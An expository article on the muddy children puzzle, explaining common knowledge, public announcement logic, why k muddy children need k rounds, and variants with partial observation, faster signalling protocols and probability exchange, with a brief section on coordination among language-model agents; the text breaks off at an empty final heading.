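# How many public announcements AI agents need for common knowledge: the muddy children puzzle and coordinated action

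## The puzzle, and the difference between everyone knowing and common knowledge

The muddy children puzzle is a logic puzzle about what members of a group can deduce from one another's ignorance. Logicians use it to introduce epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, and computer scientists use it to think about machines that must act together when each has only a partial view. In the puzzle, a speaker tells the group something every member may already have seen, yet the announcement changes what they can deduce.

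*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) quotes in full a standard wording of the puzzle that goes back to the logician Jon Barwise. Of n children who have been playing, k have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees every forehead except its own. The father arrives and says, "At least one of you has mud on your head." He then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that they have mud on their own head. The children are perceptive, truthful and good at reasoning. In each round, the father asks the question once, and the children all answer at the same time and hear each other's answers. The solution is that every child says "no" in the first k − 1 rounds and the muddy children all say "yes" in round k. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) points out that if the father instead asks whether they know *whether* they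 are muddy, the clean children can say "yes" too, one round later.

Suppose first that Alice is the only muddy child. She sees that the others are all clean, so when the father says that somebody is muddy, she concludes that it must be her and says "yes" in round 1. In this case, the father told her something she did not know.

Now suppose that Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Each child can see mud on someone else, so they all already know what the father tells them. In round 1 all three say "no", because none of them can tell whether they are muddy too. But if Alice were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, and after hearing the father he would have said "yes" in round 1. He said "no", so Alice now knows she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way about Alice, and both say "yes" in round 2.

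Without the father's announcement, Bob would answer "no" even if he saw no mud, because for all he knew nobody was muddy. Alice would therefore learn nothing from his "no". Halpern and Moses prove by induction that if the father asks his questions without making the announcement first, the children will answer "no" every time, however many of them are muddy.

### What the father's sentence adds

With two muddy children, everybody knew the fact beforehand, so whatever they gained must be knowledge about each other's knowledge. Call the fact m: "at least one child is muddy". Epistemic logic describes knowledge by means of possible worlds, the complete ways things could be, given what is publicly established so far. In the textbook treatment by van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015), in *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, an agent knows a fact when the fact holds in every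 world which that agent considers possible. K_a m is short for "Alice knows m", and nobody can know something false. Three further notions build on K:

- E m, "everyone knows m", holds when each agent in the group knows m.
- E^k m, mutual knowledge of depth k, piles these up: E^1 m is just E m, E^2 m means that everyone knows that everyone knows m, and so on for k levels.
- C m, common knowledge of m, holds when E^k m holds for every finite k.

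The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the gap between E and C with a classroom example. All the students in a class know that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she is the only one who knows. When one of them says it aloud, the students learn nothing new about the instructor, but each now knows that the others know, and knows that they know that she knows.

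Before the father speaks, Alice and Bob are in the same position as the students. Both know m, since each sees the other's mud. But as far as Alice knows, her own forehead could be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud and would not know m. Alice therefore does not know that Bob knows m, and by the same argument Bob does not know that Alice knows m. So E m holds and E^2 m fails. With k muddy children, mutual knowledge of m has depth k − 1 before the announcement, and the children need depth k to reach the answer.

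The father's announcement supplies the missing level of knowledge, and all the others, because it is public. A public announcement is a truthful statement that all agents receive together, and it is common knowledge that all of them have received and believed it. If he instead takes each child aside and whispers m, unnoticed by the rest, the children are no better off than before. *Introduction and Overview*, the first chapter of the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge* by Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, adds a twist in which every child has secretly planted a microphone on every other child. Each child now overhears all the whispers, so everyone knows that everyone has heard m, but m is still not common knowledge because no child knows about the others' microphones. This is enough for two muddy children to solve the puzzle, since Alice now knows that Bob knows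 m. With three, Alice would need to know that Bob knows that Charlie knows m, which she doesn't because she has no idea that Bob was listening in.

A single announcement can produce infinitely many levels of knowledge without the children working through them one by one. Fagin and colleagues explain that the announcement puts the children in a situation in which everyone knows both that m is true and that they are in this situation. Since everyone knows they are in the situation, and everyone in it knows m, everyone knows that everyone knows m. Repeating this step gives each further level. All the levels hold as soon as the father stops speaking, whether or not any child thinks about them.

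### One announcement, k rounds

One announcement is enough to make m common knowledge, if it is fully public. A muddy child then needs k rounds to learn its own state. The common summary of the puzzle, "common knowledge requires repeated announcements", confuses the number of announcements with the number of rounds. With forty muddy children, m is common knowledge before the father asks his first question, and the forty rounds that follow don't add to that common knowledge of m.

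Yamada (2026), in *Properties of Public Announcements as Operators*, treats a public announcement as an operation on a set of possible worlds that deletes every world in which the statement is false. If the statement is about a plain fact, such as who is muddy, and not about what anybody knows, announcing it twice gives the same result as announcing it once. The children therefore learn nothing more if the father repeats his statement.

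This does not always hold for statements about knowledge. An extreme case is "it is raining and you do not know it", which can be true when spoken but becomes false once the listener has taken it in. *Eventual and Strong Eventual Notions in Public Announcements* (2026) gives sentences of this form as the most typical example of statements made false by their own announcement. The children's answers are also statements about knowledge. With three muddy children, "none of us knows" is true in both round 1 and round 2, but it eliminates the worlds with exactly one muddy child in round 1 and those with exactly two in round 2.

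*Grounded Continuation* (2026), a paper on checking conversations with language models, counts the possible worlds when two of three children are muddy. There are eight at the start. The father's sentence leaves seven, the "no" of round 1 leaves four, and round 2 leaves one. After round 1 it is common knowledge that at least two children are muddy, and that fact also needed only one public event. So the number of rounds reflects how many successive facts the children have to make public before a muddy child can identify its own state, not how often any one fact needs repeating.

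Halpern and Moses have terms that fit the two questions. *Fact publication* turns a fact that is not yet common knowledge into common knowledge, as the father does by announcing m. *Fact discovery* starts from distributed knowledge, which is what the group would know if its members pooled everything they knew, and ends with particular members knowing the fact explicitly. Together the children can see every forehead, so who is muddy is distributed knowledge from the start. The rounds let them discover it slowly, though the father could have told them directly by pointing at Alice and Bob.

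Repeated messages do add levels of knowledge in one case, which may be why the confused summary seems plausible. Van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues describe Ann e-mailing Bob about a dinner. Bob reads the message, but Ann does not know that he has. When he replies, she learns that he read it, but he does not know whether she has read his reply. Each further e-mail adds one more level, but no number of e-mails produces common knowledge, and the same is generally true of any channel where delivery is uncertain. A telephone call produces common knowledge at once because it gives Ann and Bob a public channel.

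The answer "one" is partly true by definition, because part of what makes an announcement public is common knowledge that everyone received it. Halpern and Moses derive common knowledge of m from the assumption that it is already common knowledge that the children know whatever the father announces publicly. His announcement turns common knowledge that the children hear and trust him into common knowledge about the mud. The difficulty therefore lies in the channel that carries the announcements rather than in their number.

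A more radical doubt is whether anything is ever public in this sense. The philosopher Harvey Lederman imagines two people looking at a toy sailboat with a 300 cm mast, each in full view of the other. He argues that they lack common knowledge even that the mast is taller than 100 cm, because eyesight is inexact. Suppose the margin of error is 10 cm. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to one of them, then for all she knows it may look 290 cm to the other, who would then have to allow that it looks 280 cm to her. Twenty such steps reach 100 cm, and common knowledge fails. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept the argument and answer it with an account from the philosopher David Lewis's work on conventions. On that account, a shared situation gives everyone a *reason to believe* the fact, a reason to believe that the others have such a reason, and so on up.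 People can have these reasons even when they lack strict knowledge. The muddy children puzzle avoids the problem only by stipulating that each forehead is plainly muddy or plainly clean and that everyone hears the father clearly.

### Where the puzzle comes from

The earliest source van Ditmarsch could find is an 1823 footnote in which two French editors of Rabelais explain the party game *pince-sans-rire*. Players pinch a neighbour's nose or chin and try not to laugh. Two of them have blackened their fingers with burnt cork, and each person they smear thinks everyone is laughing at somebody else. Van Ditmarsch admits that one has to read a puzzle into this, and he found nothing similar between the 1830s and the 1930s. Maurice Kraitchik printed a recognisable version in 1942, about three philosophers whose faces a joker has painted black, and J. E. Littlewood published one in 1953 about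 three ladies in a railway carriage. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Littlewood with first publication, but Kraitchik's book came earlier.) In both versions, one person suddenly realises the truth from the others' laughter. Nobody makes an announcement, and neither version specifies when the other two should work it out. George Gamow and Marvin Stern told the story in 1958 with forty unfaithful wives in a larger population. Barwise published his muddy children version in 1981, and Halpern and Moses adopted it in a 1984 conference paper, the first version of their 1990 article. They connected the puzzle to distributed computing, where processors with separate memories can share information only by sending messages. They warned that it is far from obvious how to reproduce the father's public announcement in such a system.

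### Why groups of AI agents raise the same question

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model reads messages and chooses what to say or do next. Groups of these agents often share a channel, and channels differ in how closely they match the father's public announcement. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test environment for such groups, has a broadcast protocol that sends each message to all other agents at once and gives every agent the compiled history each round. It also has a shared file store, which agents read when they choose, so one agent may have read a note without knowing who else has. The agents in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) were not told that their memory was shared. Two such agents can read the same sentence without either knowing that the other knows what it says, like Alice and Bob before the father spoke. Whether a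 group can act on one message or needs rounds of replies first therefore depends on what the channel guarantees and what the agents still have to find out.

The puzzle's answers, one announcement and k rounds, depend on three assumptions that real agents may not meet. First, every child sees every other forehead correctly. Second, the announcement is public and honest. If the speaker is wrong, the group may believe the announcement but cannot know it. Even an honest message may not keep its meaning. According to *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), meanings can drift from round to round in exchanges between language-model agents without an obvious error at any step. Third, every child reasons perfectly. This is open to doubt at least where agents see only some of the others. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) found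 that the models they tested did much worse in that case than in the standard puzzle.

The agents must also know that the others see, hear and reason as they should. Fagin and colleagues show that with k muddy children, this knowledge must be k − 1 levels deep, where the first level is that everyone knows it, the second is that everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie are all muddy and all heard the father. If Alice thinks it possible that Bob thinks it possible that Charlie missed the announcement, she cannot say "yes" in round 3.

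## Why k muddy children need k rounds

The number of rounds follows from counting possible worlds. Suppose again that Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean, and write each world as three digits, one per child in that order, with 1 for muddy and 0 for clean. The actual world is 110, one of eight possible worlds from 000 to 111. *A Model for Knowledge*, the second chapter of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, arranges them as the corners of a cube. An edge joins two worlds that differ in a single digit and is labeled with the name of the child whose digit differs, because that child cannot tell the two worlds apart. Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, so her edge runs from 110 to 010. She will know whether she is muddy once one of those two worlds is ruled out.

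### Three children, two of them muddy

| | Worlds left | Alice's candidates | Bob's candidates | Carol's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | 8 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After his announcement | 7 | 110, 010 | 110, 100 | 110, 111 |
| After round 1 (all say "no") | 4 | 110 | 110 | 110, 111 |
| After round 2 (Alice and Bob say "yes") | 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

When the father says that at least one child is muddy, he rules out 000. Every child can see mud and had already ruled out 000, so each still has the same two candidates as before. But the announcement changes what a child would know in some of the other worlds. Bob's second candidate is 100, where only Alice is muddy. In that world, Alice could not have told 100 from 000 before the announcement. Now she could, and she would say "yes". Likewise, Bob would say "yes" in 010, and Carol would in 001.

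In round 1 all three say "no", which rules out 100, 010 and 001 and leaves 110, 101, 011 and 111. Alice and Bob can each rule out the only state in which they would be clean, so they know that they are muddy. Carol cannot yet tell whether the state is 110 or 111. In round 2 Alice and Bob say "yes" and Carol says "no". These answers rule out 111, where nobody could have said "yes" yet, and 101 and 011, where Carol would have said "yes". Only 110 remains, so Carol learns that she is clean.

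The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* works through the same case but ends with three worlds, because it treats round 2 as an announcement only that some child knows its state. That announcement deletes only 111. The children can still tell the remaining worlds apart, because 110, 101 and 011 differ from one another in two digits and each child sees two foreheads. Wehbe, in *Computing with Common Knowledge*, also takes account of who answered, which leaves a single world. Van Ditmarsch (2025) writes in *Muddy Waters* that he was surprised to find that the two treatments can give different results. After some other opening announcements, the children all learn their states only if they see who steps forward.

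### The induction for any number of children

A round is silent if every child answers "no". After the father's announcement and j silent rounds, the remaining worlds are exactly those with at least j + 1 muddy children. The proof is by induction on j.

- For j = 0, the father has spoken and no round has taken place. He has deleted the one world with no muddy children, so every world left has at least one.
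- Suppose the claim holds after j silent rounds, and the father asks again. In a world with exactly j + 1 muddy children, a muddy child's other candidate is the world in which it is clean. That world has only j muddy children and has already gone, so the child would say "yes". In a world with more than j + 1, changing any one child's digit still leaves at least j + 1 muddy children, so every child has two candidates and says "no". Another silent round therefore deletes the worlds with exactly j + 1 muddy children and no others.

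If k children are muddy, nobody can say "yes" in the first k − 1 rounds. Those rounds rule out every world with fewer than k muddy children, so the muddy children all say "yes" in round k. A clean child sees k muddy foreheads and can't tell whether k or k + 1 children are muddy until the muddy children answer.

Gammie (2011), in *Theory MuddyChildren*, started from the instruction that a child should speak up when it knows its state, and used a program to work out what a child following it would do. In essence, the child counts the muddy foreheads it sees and waits that many rounds. An earlier automatic search had found proofs of the solution for up to four muddy children. Balco, Frittella and colleagues (2016), in *Tool support for reasoning in display calculi*, used a computer to check a proof for every number of children and every k. Their proof requires the children's ability to see one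 another to be known only to depth k, which is weaker than common knowledge.

If forty children are muddy, each of them sees thirty-nine others and can tell in advance that the first thirty-eight rounds will be silent. The children still can't skip those rounds, because they would not agree on how many to skip. A clean child sees forty muddy foreheads, so it would skip thirty-nine rounds rather than thirty-eight. A muddy child's reasoning also depends on what the others would do if it were clean. In that case, the other muddy children would each see thirty-eight muddy foreheads and skip thirty-seven rounds. Every child can predict the early silence, but the prediction is not common knowledge.

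### The same questions without the announcement

Without the father's announcement, every world is possible. In each one, every child is left with two worlds they cannot rule out, one where they are muddy and one where they are clean, so every child says "no". Because the children would give the same answer in every world, it eliminates none of them, however many times the father asks. As van Ditmarsch explains, the children's ignorance is already common knowledge, so they learn nothing when they hear it confirmed.

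Halpern and Moses reach the same result without counting worlds. A truthful child with a clean forehead never says "yes", so if nobody is muddy, every answer is always "no". Suppose every answer is also always "no" when k children are muddy, and consider k + 1 muddy children. Each muddy child sees k muddy foreheads and has heard only "no", which is exactly what a clean child sees and hears when k children are muddy. Since the clean child says "no" in that situation, the muddy child does too.

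The father's announcement invalidates the first step of this argument. Without it, a lone muddy child has the same information as she would if all the children were clean. Because the father is truthful, his announcement that one of them is muddy lets her rule out that possibility.

### What the announcement adds

The cube also shows how many levels of "everyone knows" hold for m, the statement that at least one child is muddy. Everyone knows m if m is true in the actual world and in every world one edge away. Everyone knows that everyone knows m if m is also true in every world two edges away. In general, E^k m ("everyone knows" repeated k times) holds when m is true in every world within k edges of the actual world.

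The only world where m is false is 000. It is two edges away from 110, because Alice's edge leads to 010 and Bob's edge leads from there to 000. So at 110, E m holds and E^2 m fails. Each edge changes one digit, so with k muddy children 000 is k edges away. Before the father speaks, mutual knowledge of m therefore has depth exactly k − 1.

Common knowledge of m requires that no path of any length leads to a world where m is false. The father's announcement deletes the only such world, along with every path to it. For any k, this single announcement therefore takes the children from E^(k−1) m directly to C m.

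After j silent rounds, every remaining world has at least j + 1 muddy children, so it is common knowledge that at least j + 1 are muddy. *Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant?* (2007) makes the step from each round to the next the key lemma of its solution. If the children have common knowledge that at least p are muddy, and they learn that the number is not exactly p, they gain common knowledge that at least p + 1 are muddy. The starting fact must be common knowledge, not just known to each child, so they need the father's statement for the case p = 1.

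A silent round thus works as a public announcement. *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic* (2024) writes out its content for three children. Alice's part is ¬(K_a m_a ∨ K_a ¬m_a), where m_a stands for "Alice is muddy". This means that she does not know whether she is muddy. The full announcement combines this with the same statement about each of the other two children. Silence carries this information only because somebody would have spoken if the facts had been different, and because all the children notice together that nobody did. The father's repeated question separates the rounds, so the children can tell a silent round from an unfinished one.

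### Announcements that make themselves false

Wehbe uses two muddy children to show that a truthful public announcement does not always become common knowledge. After the father's statement, both children say at the same time that they do not know whether they are dirty. Each then realises that she is, which makes what they said false, although it was true when they said it. Since nobody can know something false, it cannot have become common knowledge.

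With three muddy children, "nobody knows their own state" is still true after the first silent round, but it isn't common knowledge, because none of the children knows it is true. Alice thinks she may be clean, and if she were, the other two would by now have worked out that they are muddy. The silence does make it common knowledge that nobody knew their own state when the father asked.

One announcement is enough to make a plain fact about the world common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives this as a theorem and extends it to every *successful* sentence, meaning one that always remains true after it is announced. The fact must be one that speaking doesn't change. For example, if a first-time visitor steps off the plane in Amsterdam and truthfully says that she has never made a statement there, saying so makes it false.

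Sentences about knowledge are also successful if they only attribute knowledge and never deny it. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi proved in 2006 that a sentence is successful if it is built from plain facts and their negations using "and", "or", "Alice knows that" and "it is common knowledge that". Sentences containing "does not know" can be unsuccessful, but not all of them are. *True Lies* (2016) lists "Alice does not know p" among the successful sentences. If Alice does not know p, she considers some world possible in which p is false. She does not know p in that world either, so the announcement does not rule it out, and she still does not know p.

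The children's "no" is different because it combines the ignorance of several children. Suppose Alice and Bob are both muddy and the father has spoken. If they heard only that Alice does not know her state, Bob would learn that he is muddy, but Alice would remain ignorant. Likewise, hearing only that Bob does not know his state would inform only Alice. When they hear both statements at once, both children learn that they are muddy, and both statements become false. No simple rule identifies which combinations stay true after they are announced. Holliday and Icard found a complete test in 2010 for sentences about a single agent, and *Characterizing Successful Formulas* (2012) partly extended it to groups.

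The effect of announcing a sentence can also depend on earlier announcements. Until the father speaks, "nobody knows their own state" is common knowledge, and repeating it changes nothing. After he speaks, it can never be common knowledge, and announcing it n times to n children would eliminate every possible world. Yamada proves that repeating a sentence eventually eliminates every possible world, whatever the agents know at the start, if and only if the sentence can never be both true and common knowledge. "It is raining and you do not know it" meets this condition, but "nobody knows their own state" does not, because it was common knowledge before the father spoke.

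### Public announcement logic

Public announcement logic formalizes this reasoning. Plaza introduced it in 1989 as "public communications", and according to *Dynamic epistemic logics*, his page about the work, he supplied both a semantics and a complete set of axioms. The logic adds to epistemic logic the expression [F!]G, which means that G holds after the public announcement of F. We evaluate it by deleting every world in which F is false and checking whether G is true at the actual world in what remains. If F was already false at the actual world, [F!]G counts as true by default, because the logic covers only truthful announcements. If N stands for "nobody knows their own state", the solution of the puzzle is [m!][N!]^(k−1) K_a m_a for each muddy child a, which means that after the father's statement m and k − 1 silent rounds, the child knows that it is muddy.

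One of the axioms is [F!]K_a G ↔ (F → K_a [F!]G). It means that Alice knows G after a true announcement of F exactly when she already knew that G would be true after F was announced. With this axiom and three simpler ones, a logician can turn any statement about what individual agents know after an announcement into a statement about what they knew before it. But Baltag, Moss and Solecki (1998) proved that once the language includes common knowledge, some statements about announcements have no equivalent without announcements. They gave a complete proof system that covers those statements too. They also extended the logic to private messages by adding a second model, which represents what each agent thinks may have just happened.

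The formula above is finite for any particular k, but the father's asking "over and over" is harder to express. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller and Moss showed in 2005 that no mechanically generated list of axioms is complete for a language that can also express "after any number of repetitions".

Two announcements in a row can always be replaced by one. Announcing F and then G has the same effect as announcing that F is true and that G would be true after F was announced. With three children, the father's sentence and one silent round leave the same four possible worlds as the single sentence "at least two of you are muddy". In the same way, one announcement could replace the father's sentence and all k − 1 silent rounds. The children need those rounds because the father says so little and they may only answer his question.

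## What sets the number of rounds: the announcement, who sees whom, and how much an answer may say

The number of rounds can change if the father announces something else, if some children cannot see some of the others, or if the children may do more than answer his question. From here on, he asks the children if they know whether they are muddy or clean, so clean children can also say "I know".

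### What the announcement rules out

Suppose k children are muddy and the father says "at least q of you are muddy". His statement removes every world with fewer than q muddy children. The first silent round then removes the worlds with exactly q, the second removes those with q + 1, and so on. The muddy children learn their state in round k − q + 1, and the clean ones learn theirs one round later.

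If seven of ten children are muddy and the announcement is "at least five are muddy", two silent rounds rule out totals of five and six. The muddy children say "I know" in round 3, and the clean ones say it in round 4. If the announcement had been "at least seven are muddy", the muddy children would have known in round 1, because each of them sees only six muddy children.

When the announcement is "at most q", the clean children find out first. Suppose seven of ten children are muddy and the announcement is "at most eight". A clean child sees seven muddy foreheads and cannot tell whether there are seven or eight. If there were eight, the two clean children would each see eight and would know in round 1 that they were clean. When nobody claims to know in round 1, the three clean children learn that they are clean, and they say so in round 2. The muddy children follow in round 3. Gabay and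 colleagues give one formula for both "at least q" and "at most q": the first round in which anybody knows is |k − q| + 1. It does not apply to "at least zero" or "at most ten", which rule out nothing and so never help anybody.

In *A Note on a Generalization of the Muddy Children Puzzle*, Gierasimczuk and Szymanik (2011) let the father use any *generalized quantifier*, which here means an expression such as "most", "a third" or "an even number" whose truth depends only on how many children are muddy and how many are clean. Each announcement allows some numbers of muddy children and excludes others. The number of rounds until any child knows is the distance from the true number to the nearest excluded one. With seven muddy children, "at least five" excludes four, which is three away, so again nobody knows until round 3. "An even number" excludes both neighbours of every even number, so all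 the children know at once, without reasoning about each other's answers.

For a given group, a true announcement solves the puzzle if and only if it rules out at least one number of muddy children between zero and the size of the group. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik call a quantifier *positively active* if this holds for groups of every size in which the announcement can be true. They prove that these are exactly the quantifiers that make the puzzle solvable for any number of children, however many are muddy. "At least one" and "most" are positively active, but "at most five" is not, because it rules out nothing in a group of five or fewer.

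Their result covers only announcements about numbers. An announcement that names children can leave a child permanently unable to learn their own state. In *Muddy Waters*, van Ditmarsch gives the example of a father who says "Bob or Carol is muddy, or both are". For every world this leaves possible, there is another that differs only in whether Alice is muddy. Bob and Carol can see Alice, but their answers never depend on whether she is muddy, so she never finds out. But an announcement that rules out just one of the eight worlds, no matter which, eventually lets all three children learn their states.

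Van Ditmarsch also analyses a riddle by Gerhard Woeginger, in which Santa puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes without telling them which colours he used. Each time a bell rings, the gnomes who know their own colour leave. Santa says only that he chose the colours so that every gnome can work out its own. A gnome with a unique colour could never identify it, so his statement means that each colour occurs at least twice. A gnome who sees just one hat of some colour therefore leaves at the first bell.

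In the riddle, the number of rounds can also depend on what the other agents are wearing. Suppose eight gnomes wear rose hats, and the only other hats are two white and two black ones. The gnomes in white and black hats leave at the first bell. The rose gnomes then know that their own hats are neither white nor black, so they leave at the second bell, although each sees seven rose hats and might expect to wait until the seventh.

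### Who sees whom

When every child can see all the others, the children can solve the puzzle by counting. Every muddy child sees the same number of muddy foreheads, and every clean child sees one more. Gierasimczuk and Szymanik therefore need only 2n + 1 states to describe the puzzle for n children, one for each possible total and one for each number a child might see. For ten children, that is 21 states instead of 1,024 worlds.

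This shortcut fails when the agents see only some of the others. Two muddy agents may then see different things, and it matters which agents are muddy as well as how many. An observation matrix records who sees whom. It is a table of 0s and 1s, with a 1 in row i and column j if agent i sees agent j's state. Gabay and colleagues have no closed formula for an arbitrary matrix, so they find the answer by eliminating worlds:

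1. Start with all the worlds that fit the announcement.
2. For each agent, pick out the remaining worlds that match what it sees. If its own state is the same in all of them, it knows its state.
3. Work out in the same way who would know in every other remaining world. Delete each world in which a different set of agents would know.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round deletes nothing.

Step 3 assumes that the agents know the whole matrix and know that the others know it. If agent 2 didn't know what agent 1 could see, it couldn't conclude anything from agent 1's silence.

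In a small example, agent 1 sees agents 2 and 3, agent 2 sees only agent 3, and agent 3 sees nobody. All three are muddy, so the actual world is 111, and somebody has announced that at least one of them is muddy.

| | Worlds left | Who would say "I know" in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| After the announcement | 100, 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | Agent 1, in 100 |
| After round 1 (silent) | 010, 001, 110, 101, 011, 111 | Agent 2, in 010 and 110 |
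| After round 2 (silent) | 001, 101, 011, 111 | Agent 3, in all four |
| After round 3 (agent 3 says "I know") | 001, 101, 011, 111 | Agent 3, in all four |

In round 1, agent 1 would know its state only if it saw two clean agents. From its silence, the others learn that at least one of agents 2 and 3 is muddy. If agent 2 saw that agent 3 was clean, it would know in round 2 that it was muddy itself. It is silent too, so agent 3 must be muddy. In round 3, agent 3 says "I know", though it has seen nobody. Agents 1 and 2 never learn their states. If each agent could see the other two, all three would have learned their states in round 3.

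In this arrangement, somebody first says "I know" in the round that matches the position of the last muddy agent in the line, no matter how many agents are muddy. If agent 3 were the only muddy one, it would need three rounds to find out, whereas with full sight it would know in round 1.

Nobody sees agent 1, so its state is not even distributed knowledge and it cannot learn whether it is muddy. Agent 1 sees that agent 2 is muddy, but agent 2 stays ignorant because agent 1 cannot convey this by saying "I know" or "I don't know".

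Round 3 deletes no worlds, because agent 3 would have said "I know" in all four that remain. In round 4 and every later round, each agent faces the same worlds and gives the same answers, so learning ends once any round deletes no worlds. A silent round can still delete worlds, as rounds 1 and 2 did, even though nobody learned its own state from round 1. Learning ends earliest in a group of two or more agents who see nobody. If they hear that at least one of them is muddy, none of them would know its state in any remaining world, so round 1 deletes nothing.

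This stopping rule limits the number of useful rounds. There are 2^n worlds before the announcement. An informative announcement deletes at least one, and the actual world always remains, so at most 2^n − 2 rounds can delete anything. The process must therefore end, but this bound is usually far too high. With full sight and an informative "at least" or "at most", every child knows its state by round n. For arbitrary matrices, Gabay and colleagues run their procedure for at most n + 1 rounds. For their ten agents, that limit is 11 rounds, while the bound from counting worlds is 1,022.

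### What the agents may say

Children in the standard puzzle can see which of the others are muddy, but they are not allowed to say so. *Cheating husbands and other stories* (Moses, Dolev and Halpern, 1986) shows how much faster a group can be with one extra signal. In its version of the puzzle, a city's queen announces that there is at least one unfaithful husband. Each wife knows whether every husband but her own is faithful, and she must shoot her own at midnight on the day she finds out that he is unfaithful. Everybody hears every shot. If n husbands are unfaithful, they all die on night n. A later, more impatient queen adds the extra signal by also letting the wives shoot into the air.

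In the muddy children version, a clap replaces the shot in the air. Everyone hears whether anybody clapped, but not who or how many. Each child counts the muddy foreheads it sees and takes the remainder after dividing by 3.

- **Round 1.** Children with remainder 0 clap. A child who sees no mud at all already knows that it is muddy, and says so.
- **Round 2.** If there was a clap in round 1, children with remainder 2 say that they are muddy. If there was none, children with remainder 1 do.
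- **Round 3.** If nobody spoke in round 2, the children who clapped in round 1 now say that they are muddy. If nobody clapped either, all the children say so.

With forty muddy children and some clean ones, each muddy child sees thirty-nine muddy foreheads (remainder 0 when divided by three) and each clean child sees forty (remainder 1). The muddy children clap in round 1. Nobody claps in round 2, because nobody has remainder 2. Each child who clapped can now reason that if it were clean, the other thirty-nine muddy children would each have seen thirty-eight (remainder 2) and clapped in round 2. So the child knows it is muddy, and it says so in round 3 instead of round 40.

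The other cases are as quick:

| Remainder of k | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (k > 1) | The muddy children clap | Silence | The muddy children speak |
| 2 | Silence | The muddy children speak | |
| 0, some children clean | The clean children clap | The muddy children speak | |
| 0, no children clean | Silence | Silence | All the children speak |

Remainders are enough because a child who sees s muddy foreheads already knows that every other child sees s − 1, s or s + 1. These three numbers always have different remainders when divided by 3, so the remainder identifies the correct one, however large s is.

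Moses and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind always finishes in two rounds. A child who claps in round 1 hears a clap whatever the others do, so it learns nothing from that round and cannot yet speak in round 2. But if children who see s − 1 muddy children and children who see s + 1 both keep quiet in round 1, a child who sees s learns nothing from that round either. So whatever the rule for clapping, some child will sometimes need a third round.

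Agents who are free to say what they see need only one round. If each child sees every forehead but its own, the children can all list the muddy ones they see at the same moment. Each child then learns from the others whether it is muddy, even if the father has said nothing about mud.

Each child can work out whether it is muddy if the children say only whether they see an odd or an even number of muddy foreheads. Suppose Alice and Bob are muddy and Carol is clean. Alice says "odd", Bob says "odd" and Carol says "even". Alice can see that Bob is muddy. If Alice were clean, Carol would see only Bob's mud and would say "odd". Carol said "even", so Alice knows she is muddy. Every child can reason this way from any other child's answer, whatever the size of the group.

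"Odd" or "even" gives one bit per child, as does "I know" or "I don't know", so the standard puzzle is slow because of the question the father asks, not the length of the answers. In most rounds the children would all give the same answer in almost every remaining world, so hearing it rules out very little. The odd-or-even answers work only if the children have agreed on the code beforehand and can hear who says what. The claps in the three-round protocol are anonymous, which limits the whole group to one shared bit per round.

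Baltag and Smets (2025), in *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values*, study a logic in which agents can gain direct access to each other's data. An agent who gains access to another's data immediately has all the distributed knowledge of the two. Such access removes the delay caused by restricted answers. In the example with three agents in a line, agent 2 would learn that it is muddy as soon as it could read what agent 1 sees. Agent 1 would learn nothing about its own state even from reading everybody's data, because no agent has observed that state.

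### Exchanging probabilities

Agents can also tell each other how likely they think something is. A Bayesian agent starts with a probability for every possible state of the world (the prior) and updates it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian agents with the same prior cannot "agree to disagree": if their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if the agents have seen different evidence.

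John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis showed in 1982 how the agents can make their probabilities for the event common knowledge. They take turns stating their current probability. After each statement, the listener rules out every state in which the speaker would have named a different number, and updates their own probability. This is the same elimination procedure, with probabilities in place of "I know" and "I don't know". If there are finitely many states, the agents can rule out states only finitely often. When neither has anything left to learn from the other's statements, their probabilities are common knowledge and hence equal.

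An online review of their paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives an example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on the favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. Their probabilities already match, but each can still learn from hearing the other's. When Abigail says "90%", Benjamin infers that she saw heads too. She may have seen the same flip as he did, so this is weaker evidence than a second flip would be, and his probability rises to about 94%. When he announces this, Abigail can work out that he also saw heads, and she moves to 94% as well.

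Agents can also repeat themselves for a long time before their answers visibly change. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which two agents take turns saying "one quarter", twice each, and then both say "three quarters". The first statement conveys nothing. Each of the next three rules out states in which the speaker would by then have been certain one way or the other, so these statements play the same role as the silent rounds in the muddy children puzzle. In another conversation, the two agents each repeat a different number for as many turns as you like before they suddenly agree.

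They also prove that any finite sequence of opinions could be the start of a rational conversation, provided that whenever one agent claims complete certainty, the other immediately agrees. An observer who has only the transcript therefore cannot tell how many more rounds the agents will need.

### How many messages approximate agreement takes

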